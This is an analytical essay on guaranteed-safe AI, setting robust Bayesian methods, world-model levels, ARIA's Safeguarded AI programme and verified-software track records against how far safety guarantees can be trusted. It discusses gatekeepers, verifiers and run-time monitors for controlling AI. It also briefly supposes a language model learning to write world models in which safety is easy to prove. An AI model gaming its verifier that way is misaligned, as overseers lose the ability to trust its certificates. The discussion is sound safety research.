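### How seriously to take the worst cases

Brittleness disappears when there are few possible outcomes. Owhadi and colleagues illustrate this with a bag of 102 coins, one of which always lands heads. If the other coins are fair and a randomly drawn coin lands heads ten times in a row, the probability that it is the trick coin is 0.91. If the others land heads only 49% of the time, the correct figure is about 0.93, and an analyst who assumes they are fair and miscounts the bag as 100 coins still gets 0.91. A small change to the model cannot make the observed tosses impossible, because heads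 has about half of an ordinary coin's probability. But suppose a model spreads probability evenly over readings between 0 and 1, recorded to three decimals. Each reading then has only about a thousandth of the probability, and moving that much makes the observed reading impossible.

Every real instrument has finitely many possible readings, so robustness depends on how the permitted error compares with the probability of the recorded value. This favours coarse records. Over a few trials, a pass-or-fail record of a valve is robust in this sense, whereas a detailed trace of its pressure may not be. Owhadi and colleagues likewise suggest that reduced models may be safer than very detailed ones when information is limited.

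Another objection is that the worst models are rigged, because the gap in model *b* lies exactly where the reading fell and nobody could have put it there beforehand. Owhadi and colleagues reply that the worst prior in robust Bayesian analysis always depends on the data, so the objection would dismiss the whole method. They are right about that. In the earlier example, the worst contamination also went to whichever failure rate fitted the record best.

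But an engineer can instead ask, before running the experiment, how often two models would disagree. Under model *a*, a reading has a probability of only about 0.0004 of falling in a gap 0.001 wide. On nearly all other readings, models *a* and *b* agree closely. A gap at a place fixed in advance therefore matters little for a frequentist guarantee.

Even this more lenient test has an exception. Suppose that none of the candidates is true. Moving one billionth of the prior weight to the truth changes the prior by one billionth in total variation, yet with enough data the posterior converges to the truth instead of the closest wrong candidate. Arbitrarily similar priors can thus lead to different conclusions in the long run, and which prior an engineer has depends on whether somebody thought of the right theory.

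Economists have proposed discarding priors that predicted the data poorly. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (2021) updates a prior only if it gave the observed event at least a set fraction of the highest probability that any prior in the set gave it. Model *b* gave the reading roughly 800,000 times less probability than model *a*, so almost any threshold would remove it. The rule does not help with the α = 2 example, where the worst prior gave the data 1.25 times the reference probability and the most any prior could give was 2 times. Every threshold up to about 0.6 would keep that worst prior. The rule also keeps the theory that the system fails only in deployment, because that theory predicted the clean tests perfectly.

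The choice of distance also matters, because total variation barely registers a narrow gap and a stricter distance might exclude models that have one. Relative entropy, which the previous section used to measure the fit of theories, is the usual suggestion, but it can still admit model *b*. It becomes infinite when a candidate rules out something that can happen, whereas model *b* makes readings in the gap a billion times less likely but still possible. With a gap of 0.001, the relative entropy between the two models, averaged over θ, is less than 0.01, so a neighbourhood of that size contains model *b*.

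Owhadi and colleagues grant that closeness in relative entropy secures the lenient kind of robustness, which is judged before the data are seen. But they object that nobody can verify this closeness from discrete data, and that it is a strong assumption for a safety-critical system. They leave open what condition would make Bayesian inference stable. They contrast this with solving differential equations numerically, where engineers know which step sizes keep a simulation stable.

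### Trusting the data less

Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, keep a single prior and weaken the data instead. Ordinary Bayesian inference assumes that the model produced exactly the observed data. They assume only that it produced some unseen data whose distribution is close to that of the observed data. For closeness in relative entropy, and with an exponential distribution for the unknown size of the discrepancy, the resulting *coarsened posterior* is approximately

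*P(theory | data) ∝ P(theory) × P(data | theory)^ζ, with ζ = 1 / (1 + n/c).*

Here n is the number of observations, and 1/c is the discrepancy the user expects. The exponent resembles Grünwald and van Ommen's learning rate, but shrinks as data accumulate. In effect, the sample never counts as more than c observations, so the posterior never becomes certain.

The coarsened posterior tolerates small misfits between model and data but can still detect large ones. In one example, experimenters test whether an outcome has a probability of exactly one half, and sloppy recording shifts its frequency to 51%. After 100,000 trials at this frequency, an ordinary analysis with even prior odds gives "one half" a probability of about one in two million. With c = 1,250, which corresponds to an expected shift of about two percentage points, the coarsened posterior gives it 96%. If the frequency is 56%, which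 is more than sloppy recording should explain, that probability falls to 0.4%.

Its main benefit for safety is that it does not drive the probability of pessimistic theories close to zero. In the example of the valve that really fails 3 times in 100, the engineer ended up with odds of 14 billion to one for the 1% theory over the 10% theory. With c = 100, the same 1,000 uses give odds of about 8 to 1, so a guardrail that goes by the most alarming plausible theory would still use 10%. In the example of the two disaster theories, a million runs gave odds of 10²⁷ to one for the theory that understated the disaster rate a hundredfold. With c = 1,000, the odds are nearly even.

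Coarsening also limits how much can be learned from sound evidence. In the contamination example with c = 1,000, it keeps the upper probability of a failure rate of at least 0.001 at 0.0037 or more, however many clean trials follow. To lower that probability to 0.0000005, the engineer has to vouch for a discrepancy of no more than about 0.0001 or do without coarsening. Miller and Dunson acknowledge that coarsened posteriors can be more spread out than necessary. The method also protects only against errors that are small in the chosen distance, and it adds no theories to those already considered, so it does not help with the worn valve.

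### Neighbourhoods of the posterior

Watson and Holmes start from the other end. They accept the posterior that the analyst has computed, draw a neighbourhood of relative entropy C around it, and look for the distribution inside that makes a planned action look worst. Following work by the economists Hansen and Sargent, they show that it has a simple form:

*worst distribution ∝ posterior × exp(λ × loss).*

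The number λ grows with C, so a larger neighbourhood shifts more probability towards the states of the world in which the action does the most harm. The shift is easy to compute because the analyst only has to reweight the posterior samples.

If the loss is 1 for harm and 0 otherwise, and the posterior probability of harm is 0.1%, the worst-case probability is 0.27% in a neighbourhood of C = 0.001, 0.8% with C = 0.01, and 3.7% with C = 0.1. But if the posterior probability of harm is zero, the worst case is also zero for every C, because the exponential factor multiplies zero. A relative-entropy neighbourhood of the posterior can only give more weight to theories that already have some probability, whereas a contaminated prior can introduce a theory that the engineer left out.

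Watson and Holmes apply the method to schedules for breast cancer screening. Under the original model, the best schedule they considered starts at age 59 and repeats every 15 months. Very small neighbourhoods were enough to make another schedule preferable, but the schedules had such similar expected losses that the choice hardly mattered, so a fragile decision is not always dangerous. In a second, fictitious example about whether to fund a vaccine, the worst-case method overturned the original decision almost at once. A different method, which perturbs the posterior at random rather than in the worst direction, did not overturn it. They write that whether to trust the model in such a case depends on the context.

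### Who certifies the set?

All these methods replace a single assumption with a set, and the reported range is valid only if the set is large enough to contain the truth. Watson and Holmes call the choice of C an open problem. *Some comments about James Watson's and Chris Holmes' Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (2016) objects that such neighbourhoods are "rather abstract objects" and that their size can only be settled case by case. A valve engineer would find it hard to judge whether the truth lies within a relative entropy of 0.01, and the RKHS norm raised the same difficulty.

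Hansen and Sargent suggest a more principled criterion, under which the set includes every model that the available data could not reliably tell apart from the original. After 1,000 runs without harm, for example, harm rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 are both still credible, so both belong in the set. No amount of testing before deployment can distinguish a failure that occurs only in deployment from safety, so this criterion never excludes such a failure, and any reason to exclude it has to come from something other than the data.

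The same question applies to Miller and Dunson's constant c. In one of their simulations, they chose c "by cheating and using our knowledge of the truth". All six coarsened intervals contained the true coefficients, while three of the six ordinary 95% intervals were far from the true values.

Data can help to build the set if they come from varied sources. *Credal Learning Theory* (2024) starts from several training samples, fits a distribution to each, surrounds each distribution with its own contamination class, and includes everything in between. In a small numerical example with four samples, three possible outcomes and contamination shares from 0.1 to 0.3, the resulting set gives the second outcome a probability between 0.08 and 0.82. Most of that width reflects real disagreement among the samples, which a single average would have hidden. But the example simply assumes the contamination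 shares, and they alone have to cover conditions unlike any of the four samples.

The same question arises for guaranteed-safe AI, whose world models may return a set of distributions instead of one. A wider set is easier to believe to contain the true distribution, but it less often settles whether a system is safe. Owhadi and colleagues distinguish three outcomes for a safety certificate. If the highest probability of failure in the set is below the permitted limit, the system is safe, assuming the set contains the true distribution. If even the lowest is above the limit, the system is unsafe. If the limit lies in between, the available information is not enough to decide, although a cautious regulator may still refuse approval.

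When a failure appears only in deployment, the engineer's choice of ε determines whether the system gets a certificate. If the permitted risk is 0.005, an engineer who enters ε = 0.01 gets an upper probability of 0.01 and no certificate, while a colleague who enters ε = 0.001 gets an upper probability of 0.001 and a certificate. No number of clean trials can show which value is better.

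## What do guaranteed-safe AI proposals assume about the world?

A guaranteed-safe AI system comes with a proof about a world model, so its assumptions depend on the kind of model the developer uses. Dalrymple and colleagues rank these kinds from level 0 to level 5 by how much safety each would provide if developers got it to work. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes a robot that delivers packages in a warehouse and must not collide with workers or other robots, an example that helps to compare the levels.

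### From no model to all possible worlds

At level 0 there is no world model. The developer trains the robot, tests it and assumes the warehouse will keep resembling the training data. Nobody has written this assumption down, so an auditor has nothing to examine.

Level 1 uses a black-box simulator learned from data. The guarantee holds only if the simulator is right about every action the robot might choose, including actions that don't appear in the data. Testers can compare its predictions with events in the warehouse, but they cannot inspect how it produces them. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) observes that a simulator built from physics may state the conditions under which it is valid, whereas a learned one depends on its data and on how well it generalises. The paper also warns that accurate predictions do not establish safety, partly because a planner can favour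 actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose a simulator judges 99 of 100 routes correctly but misses the forklifts on the fastest one. A robot that looks for the fastest safe route will choose that one every time, even though the simulator is 99% accurate.

At level 2, machine learning produces many candidate causal models of what affects what in the warehouse and assigns each a probability. Testers check whether models from the scientific literature receive enough probability. The guarantee requires the candidates to include a correct model with enough probability, as did the Bayesian guardrail of Bengio and colleagues. The test cannot show that this requirement is met where the literature is wrong or doesn't cover the question.

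Level 3 adds a full audit by human experts. A warehouse manager might notice that the model has forklifts running only during the day. Level 3 assumes that the experts know every cause that matters and notice when one is missing, although an omission is harder to spot than a mistake.

At level 4, somebody proves that the model is a sound abstraction of the basic laws of physics. A computer can check the proof, and physicists have tested the laws extensively. Dalrymple and colleagues consider current theories completely accurate in certain domains, but the specification must also keep the system inside those domains. Nobody can work out from the laws alone where the workers are standing or how slippery the floor is, so someone still has to measure these things or set limits on them. The computation would also be immense. Dalrymple and colleagues hope to reduce it by building models in layers,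 the way scientists describe fluids in terms of molecules and molecules in terms of atoms.

Level 5 again has no world model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world. For example, it might require that the robot's program never command a speed above 2 metres per second. A proof checker can confirm this without any facts about warehouses, but the theorem covers only the command. The robot's actual speed also depends on its motors and the slope of the floor, and whether it hurts anyone depends on who is in the way. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that without a world model, a verifier can deal only with inputs and outputs, not with outcomes. They also mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the hardware, so even this guarantee depends on the processor running the program as written.

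Developers can combine levels in one system. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that models of sensors might reach level 5, but accept that social phenomena cannot be modelled as rigorously. A proof that the robot hits nobody needs models of both the sensors and the workers, so it is only as reliable as the weaker model.

### Allowing for more than can happen

A sound abstraction may leave out any amount of detail, but it must allow everything that can really happen. Write d(x) for the model's description of a real state x, and N(d) for the set of descriptions that the model allows one step after d. In its simplest form, without probabilities, soundness means that

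*d(x′) is in N(d(x)) for every real state x and every state x′ that can follow it.*

The model then includes whatever the warehouse does next, at every step. So if the descriptions record collisions and no sequence of events in the model contains one, no real sequence does either. Engineers call such a model an *over-approximation* because it usually includes more than can really happen.

Such a model does not have to be precise. A model in which a worker can be anywhere within 1.5 metres of where she was a second ago gives a poor forecast, but it is true as long as she moves no faster than 1.5 metres per second.

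Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of people that is both interpretable and highly accurate, since such a model would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence. They therefore propose treating human behaviour in general as *nondeterministic*. The model lists a set of things that each person might do, with no need to estimate how likely each one is, and the verifier has to show that the system is safe for all of them.

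A wider set is safer to assume, but the verifier can approve less under it. Suppose the robot travels at 2 metres per second, needs one second and 1 metre to stop, and counts as safe if it is standing still whenever a person reaches it. If the model assumes that workers never exceed 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walk, the robot has to start braking when someone comes within 2.5 metres, but the proof does not cover a worker who runs. If the model allows 8 metres per second, a fast sprint, the distance becomes 9 metres, and in a busy warehouse the robot will hardly ever move.

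A compromise is possible here because people can only run so fast, but no comparable limit applies to what they may do after reading a message. If the model of a chatbot's users allows every possible reaction, it includes users who go on to harm themselves or others, so the verifier has to reject every message. To get any message approved, the designer must exclude some reactions, and deciding which exclusions are correct takes a theory of psychology, not just physics and a proof checker. Defenders of guaranteed-safe AI generally accept that chatbots are a poor fit for the approach.

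### Can anyone model the world well enough?

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) argues that combining a world model, specification and verifier only moves the safety problem, because developers then have to convince people that the model matches reality. He would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, asking directly what could go wrong and why. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing library with about a million users, still wants formal methods used alongside other approaches.

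Guaranteed-safe AI proposals shift the problem from checking a neural network to checking a model of the world, which is easier for some systems. Engineers can examine the equations for a power grid one by one, but they cannot usefully do that with the billions of parameters in a neural network. A list of threats is also a model of the world, though a less formal one, and it can have the same gaps.

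His main example is Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro's proposal that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove their products safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds says this would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", since biologists do not yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. Other critics add that a precise answer would mean simulating whole bodies for years, starting from measurements nobody can make.

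Defenders reply that the machine could refuse every sequence that is not on a list approved by a biosafety board, so it need not work out what is safe. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly describe synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Proofs of this kind look much more achievable, but they show only that the machine keeps to the list, not that its products are safe for humans. The board has to judge whether the listed sequences are harmless, including when a customer orders several and joins them.

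Another reply is to over-approximate, which means rejecting anything that might be dangerous. A virus has to enter human cells, so a model could compare every protein that a sequence encodes with every protein on the surface of those cells, and reject the sequence if any pair might let a virus in. This would also block some useful gene therapies, and its supporters concede that it is beyond present capabilities. Even if it worked perfectly, its guarantee would cover only viruses that enter cells in this way. Toxins and crop diseases would need separate models, and people would have to anticipate those threats before they could build them.

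The most general defence of these proposals is that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs that may be wrong. This is a good answer to anyone who would reject a method merely for having assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues add that if nobody can model the world accurately enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, then presumably nobody can ensure it in any other way. A critic can agree and conclude that nobody should offer guarantees. Developers who report that 10,000 test conversations went well also rely on an assumption, that users will resemble the testers, but they claim far less than someone who states an upper limit on harm.

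Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that sufficiently accurate world models must be possible if AI systems can carry out complicated plans very reliably, as they do in many of the worst scenarios. However, an AI system planning an attack can stick to steps whose results it can predict, while a verifier has to judge whatever actions the system proposes. The verifier could refuse every action whose results it cannot predict, but it would not recognise those actions if its model made confident but wrong predictions. An AI system might also do serious harm by accident because its model is poor.

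### Narrower guarantees and run-time monitoring

Defenders can avoid many of these difficulties by choosing easier problems. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) is the founding thesis of a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In it, Dalrymple asks for early applications that are "known in principle" and "predictable in principle". Scientists should already understand the system well and be able to measure it, and small differences in its starting state should not make predictions unreliable. His examples include electricity grids, supply chains and mobile phone networks.

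This answers much of the criticism, since engineers have good models of power grids. People still affect demand, but the choices of millions of households largely average out. An operator can set limits on total demand without modelling any individual household, provided that nothing makes them all act at once.

The restriction also excludes many of the systems people most want guarantees for, such as general-purpose assistants that influence the world through what they tell people. As a solution, a 2025 call for proposals from ARIA described keeping powerful AI contained in a secure facility, where it would produce narrower applications, each with a mathematical guarantee for its own setting. A guarantee for one of these applications, such as a grid controller, does not show that the facility is secure. The facility's security depends on further assumptions about its computers and staff.

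Guarantees can also be limited to a finite period. Dalrymple's thesis proposes this, along with a simpler backup controller that takes over when the verifier cannot approve the main controller's proposed action. A shorter period gives errors in the model less time to build up. This suits a grid, where the effects of a bad decision usually appear quickly. A time limit helps less with a virus or bad advice, which may do harm long after the period ends.

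The remaining proposal is to monitor the assumptions while the system runs. In a self-driving car example from Dalrymple and colleagues, monitors check whether the conditions assumed in the world model still hold, and the car takes backup action if they do not. The guarantee applies only under those conditions, which is why the system needs a monitor, though some critics have asked why a system with a guarantee would need one.

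Monitoring works well against gradual change. If workers start walking faster from one month to the next, the warehouse robot can detect this and keep a greater distance. Monitoring does not work against the first worker who sprints towards the robot from 2.6 metres away. They approach each other at 10 metres per second, so even if the monitor detects the false assumption at once, they meet after about a quarter of a second, when the robot has barely begun to brake. With a synthetic virus, the first sign that the model is wrong might be an outbreak.

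The backup also needs a guarantee, which has to hold in the conditions that the main model failed to describe. Dalrymple and colleagues recognise this and give the backup a separate model that makes weaker assumptions and supports fewer guarantees. For example, showing that a parked car is safe takes few assumptions, but it takes more if the car has stopped somewhere dangerous, such as a railway crossing.

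### Learned models that a verifier can analyse

Delgrange proposes that if people cannot write a good enough model by hand, a machine may be able to learn one in a form that a verifier can analyse. In Delgrange's view, existing methods that verify a system during learning either fail to scale to large problems or rest on the strong assumption that we have an accurate model of everything relevant to safety or complete knowledge of how the environment works.

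Researchers can already learn models with a measurable *abstraction error*, the gap between what the model predicts and what the environment does. Delgrange points out that the usual estimates of this error assume either that a robot's experience will stay the same or that it has already explored everything. Suppose a robot's model is right everywhere except on one shortcut, where it is always wrong, and the robot has so far spent one step in 1,000 there. The measured error is 0.1%, which is correct only while the robot keeps using the shortcut that rarely. If it finds that the shortcut is fast and starts spending a fifth of its time there, the error rises to 20%.

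Delgrange wants the verifier to mark such a route as uncertified, and the robot to update its error estimates as it gathers data. This is sensible, but it raises the same problem as SafeOpt's search for new settings. Someone has to collect the first data from the shortcut on a trip that the certificate does not yet cover.

Another method that Delgrange discusses, *safe policy improvement*, keeps every model that is consistent with the data and accepts a change in the robot's behaviour only if it is an improvement under all of them. This protects against choosing the wrong model from the set. But the method guarantees only that the robot will do no worse than before, so the original behaviour must already be safe. It also needs a lot of data.

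For unfamiliar situations, Delgrange suggests that a language model write a small program to serve as the world model. A verifier checks the program against the specification and returns any counterexamples, such as a route on which the program predicts a collision. The language model then revises the program, and the robot gathers more observations. Because the verifier checks only the program, it cannot detect a collision with a forklift that the program leaves out. Delgrange also proposes rewarding the language model when its programs pass verification. That could teach it to describe worlds in which safety is easy to prove, unless the reward also depends on how well the programs predict new observations.

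Delgrange's paper is a research agenda, and considerable practical obstacles remain. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of threats and defences, reports that the predictions of generative world models are still difficult to verify at scale. It suggests tracking actions that the model predicted would be safe but that proved unsafe. Such cases can refute the assumption that a learned model is sound.

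### How ARIA's programme changed

ARIA has put £59 million behind the programme, through which Dalrymple originally aimed to build a *gatekeeper*, an AI system that would understand the real-world consequences of another AI's actions and keep it within agreed limits. He hoped to persuade the world's developers that this approach could make powerful AI safe within 15 years, with enough economic benefit along the way for them to agree to it. The programme sought world models at levels 2 to 4. Dalrymple called these models a "root of trust" for the certificate and required human teams to audit them.

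On 28 November 2025, ARIA announced that it would no longer seek one organisation to receive £18 million and develop the gatekeeper's machine learning. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading AI model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations, so he now thought many of the capabilities he had wanted to fund would arrive anyway. ARIA decided to expand the mathematical toolkit instead and said its conviction in the programme's vision was unchanged. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control. He preferred such applications partly because he expected AI to change society sooner than he had thought, and results come faster in information technology.

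ARIA later also cancelled a planned second round of projects in physical settings, though the first-round projects continue to their scheduled end. A gatekeeper restrains only systems whose owners choose to use it, and ARIA says on its *Safeguarded AI* programme page that AI progress had falsified the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available".

Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, published a new thesis in May 2026. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the programme changed direction because AI has advanced faster than expected and timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity, where she sees an urgent need and unusually good prospects.

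None of these reasons involves world models turning out to be inaccurate, so the change is not evidence that the assumptions behind the gatekeeper failed. But the programme is starting in a field where such assumptions are easier to defend. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals, argues that "pure cyber" attacks, which work by sending bits through wires, have a limited number of ways in, and defenders can in principle describe them all.

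Part of this advantage comes from the definition of pure cyber, which excludes attackers who deceive employees, tamper with supplies or exploit badly configured systems. It also excludes physical side channels, such as the timing of a machine's operations, which seL4's proofs do not cover either. ARIA cites an estimate that pure cyber accounts for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so even with perfect proofs, preventing most of the cost would depend on other defences.

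The call acknowledges that a specification may be incomplete, that a threat model may omit real attacks, and that trusted components may depend on assumptions that fail in use, so it includes an independent red team. In each eight-week cycle, the builders spend six weeks making a component and proving it secure, the red team spends a week trying to break it, and the builders spend the last week reviewing the results and choosing their next target. ARIA is now funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million.

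Ammann also hopes to extend formal methods to scientific models of epidemics, the climate and the economy. Because the causes in these fields are uncertain, she suggests that verifiers may have to check whether a model is consistent rather than correct. This is a much weaker test, since a consistent model of an epidemic can still predict the wrong number of deaths.

### What cheaper proofs change

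Formal proofs used to take too much work for most software. The work on seL4 took about 27 person-years, according to ARIA's call. AI is quickly reducing the work needed. In a 2025 benchmark that the call cites, off-the-shelf language models had to write programs from formal specifications and prove that the programs met them. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in the verification language Dafny, 44% in a version of Rust and 27% in Lean.

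AI systems have since proved open problems in mathematics and computer science, in some cases with machine-checked proofs. A small, separate program can check every step of such a proof, so nobody needs to trust the AI that found it.

This considerably weakens the objection about cost. It also helps answer another of Hatfield-Dodds's objections, that neural networks are far too large for verification tools. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the verifier can check a system's output instead of the system itself. An AI system that nobody understands can then propose an action with a proof, and the verifier only has to check the action and the proof.

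The objection about assumptions still stands. Unlike a proof in pure mathematics, a proof that a robot hits nobody depends on facts about the world, such as how fast workers can move. A proof checker will accept a valid proof whether it assumes that their top speed is 1.5 metres per second or 8.

Ammann expects the assumptions to matter more as proofs become easier to produce. As AI systems generate more proofs, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people then have to understand and audit. Ammann wants tools that show auditors counterexamples, unusual cases and hidden assumptions, so that a small team can supervise many AI agents. She also asks how a buyer or regulator can know that a proof applies to the system in front of them, which no proof about a design can establish. With a physical machine, finding out may require taking it apart.

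If the AI can produce a new proof in minutes, auditing can become easier in one respect. An engineer can delete an assumption and see whether the AI still finds a proof, or raise the assumed top speed of the workers until it no longer does. The auditors then know which assumptions matter most. In the warehouse, they would soon find that the workers' speed limit is one of these, and they would have to ask the workers whether anyone ever runs.

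## How much should a guarantee be discounted for the chance that its assumptions are false?

Suppose the workers reply that hardly anyone ever runs. The auditors then have good reason to believe that people stay within the speed limit the proof assumes, but they cannot be certain. To get a single figure for the risk of a collision, they have to combine the risk when everyone stays within the limit with the risk when somebody breaks it.

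Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, apply a basic rule of probability to this problem. If A means that every assumption is true, then

*P(harm) = P(harm | A)·P(A) + P(harm | not A)·P(not A).*

A guarantee bounds only P(harm | A), the probability of harm if its assumptions A are true. Suppose that bound is one in a million, the assumptions have a 1% chance of being false, and harm has a probability of 1% if they are false. The case where the assumptions are true adds about 1 in a million to the overall probability of harm, and the case where they are false adds 100 in a million. The total is about one in 10,000, roughly a hundred times the stated figure.

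A better proof hardly changes the total risk. If the developers lower the stated risk to one in a billion, the total falls from 101 in a million to 100. If they instead halve the chance that the assumptions are false, it falls to 51. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that, at a conference on catastrophic risks, the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Even one chance in a trillion of a mistake in the argument would be 10²⁸ times larger than that.

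The discount matters much less when the stated risk is high. With a failure allowance of 1%, as in the SafeOpt examples, the same two judgements leave the total at 1%. Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, doubt about an argument could just as well lower the risk as raise it, but if the stated probability is extremely low, almost any alternative is higher.

They also consider the chance that their own reasoning is wrong. In their main example, a report gives a risk of one in a billion, and they revise it to one in a million. A reader who is 90% sure the report's figure should stand, and gives the revised one only 10%, would still estimate the risk at about one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure.

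P(harm | not A) is the hardest number to estimate. If nothing is known about it, it could be anywhere from 0 to 1, so the total probability of harm in the first example could be anywhere from one in a million to 1%. A cautious engineer will use the upper end, which means adding all of P(not A) to the failure allowance.

### Models that can be wrong at every step

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a related discount in a footnote. Suppose a safety specification covers n steps, and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε per step. If a proof shows that the system meets the specification in the model, they argue, people should believe that it will do so in the real world with probability at least

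*(1 − ε)ⁿ.*

For ε = 0.0001 and 10,000 steps, this is 0.37. A robot that makes ten decisions a second takes 10,000 steps in under 17 minutes. To keep this at 0.99 over an eight-hour shift, ε would have to be about one in 29 million.

The formula is pessimistic because it treats every error in the model as a violation of the specification. But an average error rate of ε is not enough for the formula to hold. The probability that the model is right at all n steps is the product of the probabilities that it is right at each step, given what has happened so far. This product is at least (1 − ε)ⁿ if the chance of an error at each step never exceeds ε, whatever happened earlier.

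Suppose the warehouse robot's route takes 100 steps, and on every trip it meets one forklift that the model leaves out, at an unpredictable step. Each step has a 1% chance of being where they meet, so the formula gives a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, chance that the model holds for the whole trip. The true chance is zero, because a robot that has taken 99 steps without meeting the forklift will certainly meet it on the last.

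An engineer who knows only the error probability of each step can add these probabilities up. The chance of at least one error is at most nε, so the model is right throughout with probability at least

*1 − nε,*

however the errors depend on one another. For the forklift this gives zero, which is correct. It also gives zero for the 10,000 steps at ε = 0.0001, so without the extra condition there is no guarantee at all. The engineer loses little by using this version when the guarantee is strong. For ε = 0.000001 and 10,000 steps, the two formulas give 99.005% and 99%.

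Both can be far too pessimistic about an assumption that is either always true or always false. If the only doubt is whether somebody measured the robot's brakes correctly, and the chance of a mistake is one in 10,000, the model has a 99.99% chance of being right no matter how many steps the robot takes.

### Where could the numbers come from?

Ord and colleagues use error rates in science and medicine to estimate P(not A) roughly. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1–2% of drug administrations, even though lives depend on it. From these figures, Ord and colleagues consider one mistake per thousand simple calculations a reasonable guess.

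The more steps an argument has, the more likely it is to contain a mistake. One safety analysis of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator, put the risk that it would produce a dangerous form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps, so if each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk. The analysis did contain a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that the Earth had survived so far, but any living observer would see that their planet had survived, even in a universe where planets are often destroyed. The accelerator had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out. Their corrected estimate was even lower, below one in a trillion per year, so an argument's conclusion can be true even if the argument is flawed.

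Ord and colleagues divide flaws in an argument into errors of theory, model and calculation. A proof checker removes most calculation errors, but not errors of theory or model. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. This happened because their model ignored what one form of lithium would do, which checking their arithmetic would not have revealed.

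Bridge engineers can count failures. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that the rate later fell below 0.4% per decade. Nobody has a comparable record for AI systems with world models. The closest is the record of software with machine-checked proofs.

### How verified software has fared

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three verified programs that keep data consistent across several computers and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the layer of unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk, three were in the verification tools, and two were in specifications. One server crashed because its developers had assumed that a single read from the network would always return a whole request.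 Two bugs could make a verification tool accept incorrect programs.

Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in the verified systems in more than eight months of looking, while mature unverified systems have many. The faulty parts usually totaled only a few hundred lines, so testers could concentrate on them. A toolkit they built for this purpose detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

Compilers, which translate programs into machine code, show a similar pattern. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested many of them with randomly generated programs and reported more than 325 bugs. CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof, silently produced wrong code because of six bugs in a part that the proof did not cover. Two more bugs came from its formal description of a processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number. But after six CPU-years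 of testing, Yang and colleagues had found in CompCert's verified middle section none of the kinds of errors they had found in every other compiler.

The seL4 developers expect the same of their operating-system kernel. They advise anyone worried about the proof to worry about its assumptions, which are "much more likely to cause problems". One assumption is that no attached device overwrites the kernel's memory directly. Showing this may require proofs about the software that controls such devices, which the kernel's proof does not supply.

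The most encouraging evidence comes from HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA that applied formal methods to vehicles. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, describe how a red team took control of an ordinary quadcopter in flight. Researchers then rebuilt much of its software with formal methods. The red team had six weeks and the complete source code, but could not break in again. In a later test, the attackers started with full control of one section of the on-board computer and destroyed the camera application there, but could not disturb the flight. DARPA's *HACMS* reports that the attackers also failed against a helicopter with two test pilots on board.

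The red team's final report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), is more reserved. The team credits the vehicles with an "unprecedented level of security" against many important kinds of attack, but says that vulnerabilities remained. The attackers could make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles because its designers had modelled its braking poorly. An aircraft also left the area its software was supposed to keep it in. The team traced both problems to specifications that did not match what people intended. It also found that non-expert users sometimes thought the tools guaranteed more than they did. Physical attacks and many aspects of communications security were outside the programme's scope from the start.

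These counts do not give a value of P(not A) for AI. The figure of sixteen bugs in three programs depends on how hard people looked, and it does not measure how often a bug causes harm in use. Fonseca and colleagues studied research prototypes and warn against generalising from so few. The attackers' failures in HACMS show only what one team could not do in a limited time.

Compiler proofs rest on assumptions about code and processors that engineers designed, and engineers can often close a gap once somebody finds it. CompCert's developer responded to the bug reports partly by extending the proof. By contrast, a world model for an AI system may have to describe human cells or human behaviour, which nobody designed. This is a reason to expect more false assumptions in AI than in compilers, but we can't tell from the software record how many more.

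### What testing without failures can show

Developers can measure modest risks by running the system, without any of these estimates, but measuring very small risks this way would take impractically long.

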